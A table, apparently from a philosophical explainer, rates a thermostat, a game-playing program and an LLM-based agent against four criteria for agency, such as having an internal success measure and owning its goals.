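| An agent needs an internal success measure | Borderline. It compares a reading with a set point, but this barely ranks results. | Doubtful. It plays to win, but may contain nothing that ranks results once training ends. | Largely yes. It pursues tasks and adapts in context, but part of its measure may be in outside software. |
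| An observer ascribes the purpose | Barely. A simple rule predicts it as well as a goal does. | Yes. "It wants to win" is the shortest good description. | Yes, but the goal that predicts best may not be the one in its prompt. |
| An agent's goals must be its own | No. A householder chose the target, and the device has nothing to lose. | No, if ownership requires self-maintenance. Arguably yes, if learning from results is enough. | No, if ownership requires self-maintenance. Partly, if learning is enough, since its tasks still come from users. |
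| Agency comes in degrees | Very low. It senses one quantity and cannot plan or learn. | Uneven. It chooses moves very well, but only in one game, and no longer learns. | Fairly high. It plans, uses tools and handles many tasks, but can lose track of its goal and its progress. |
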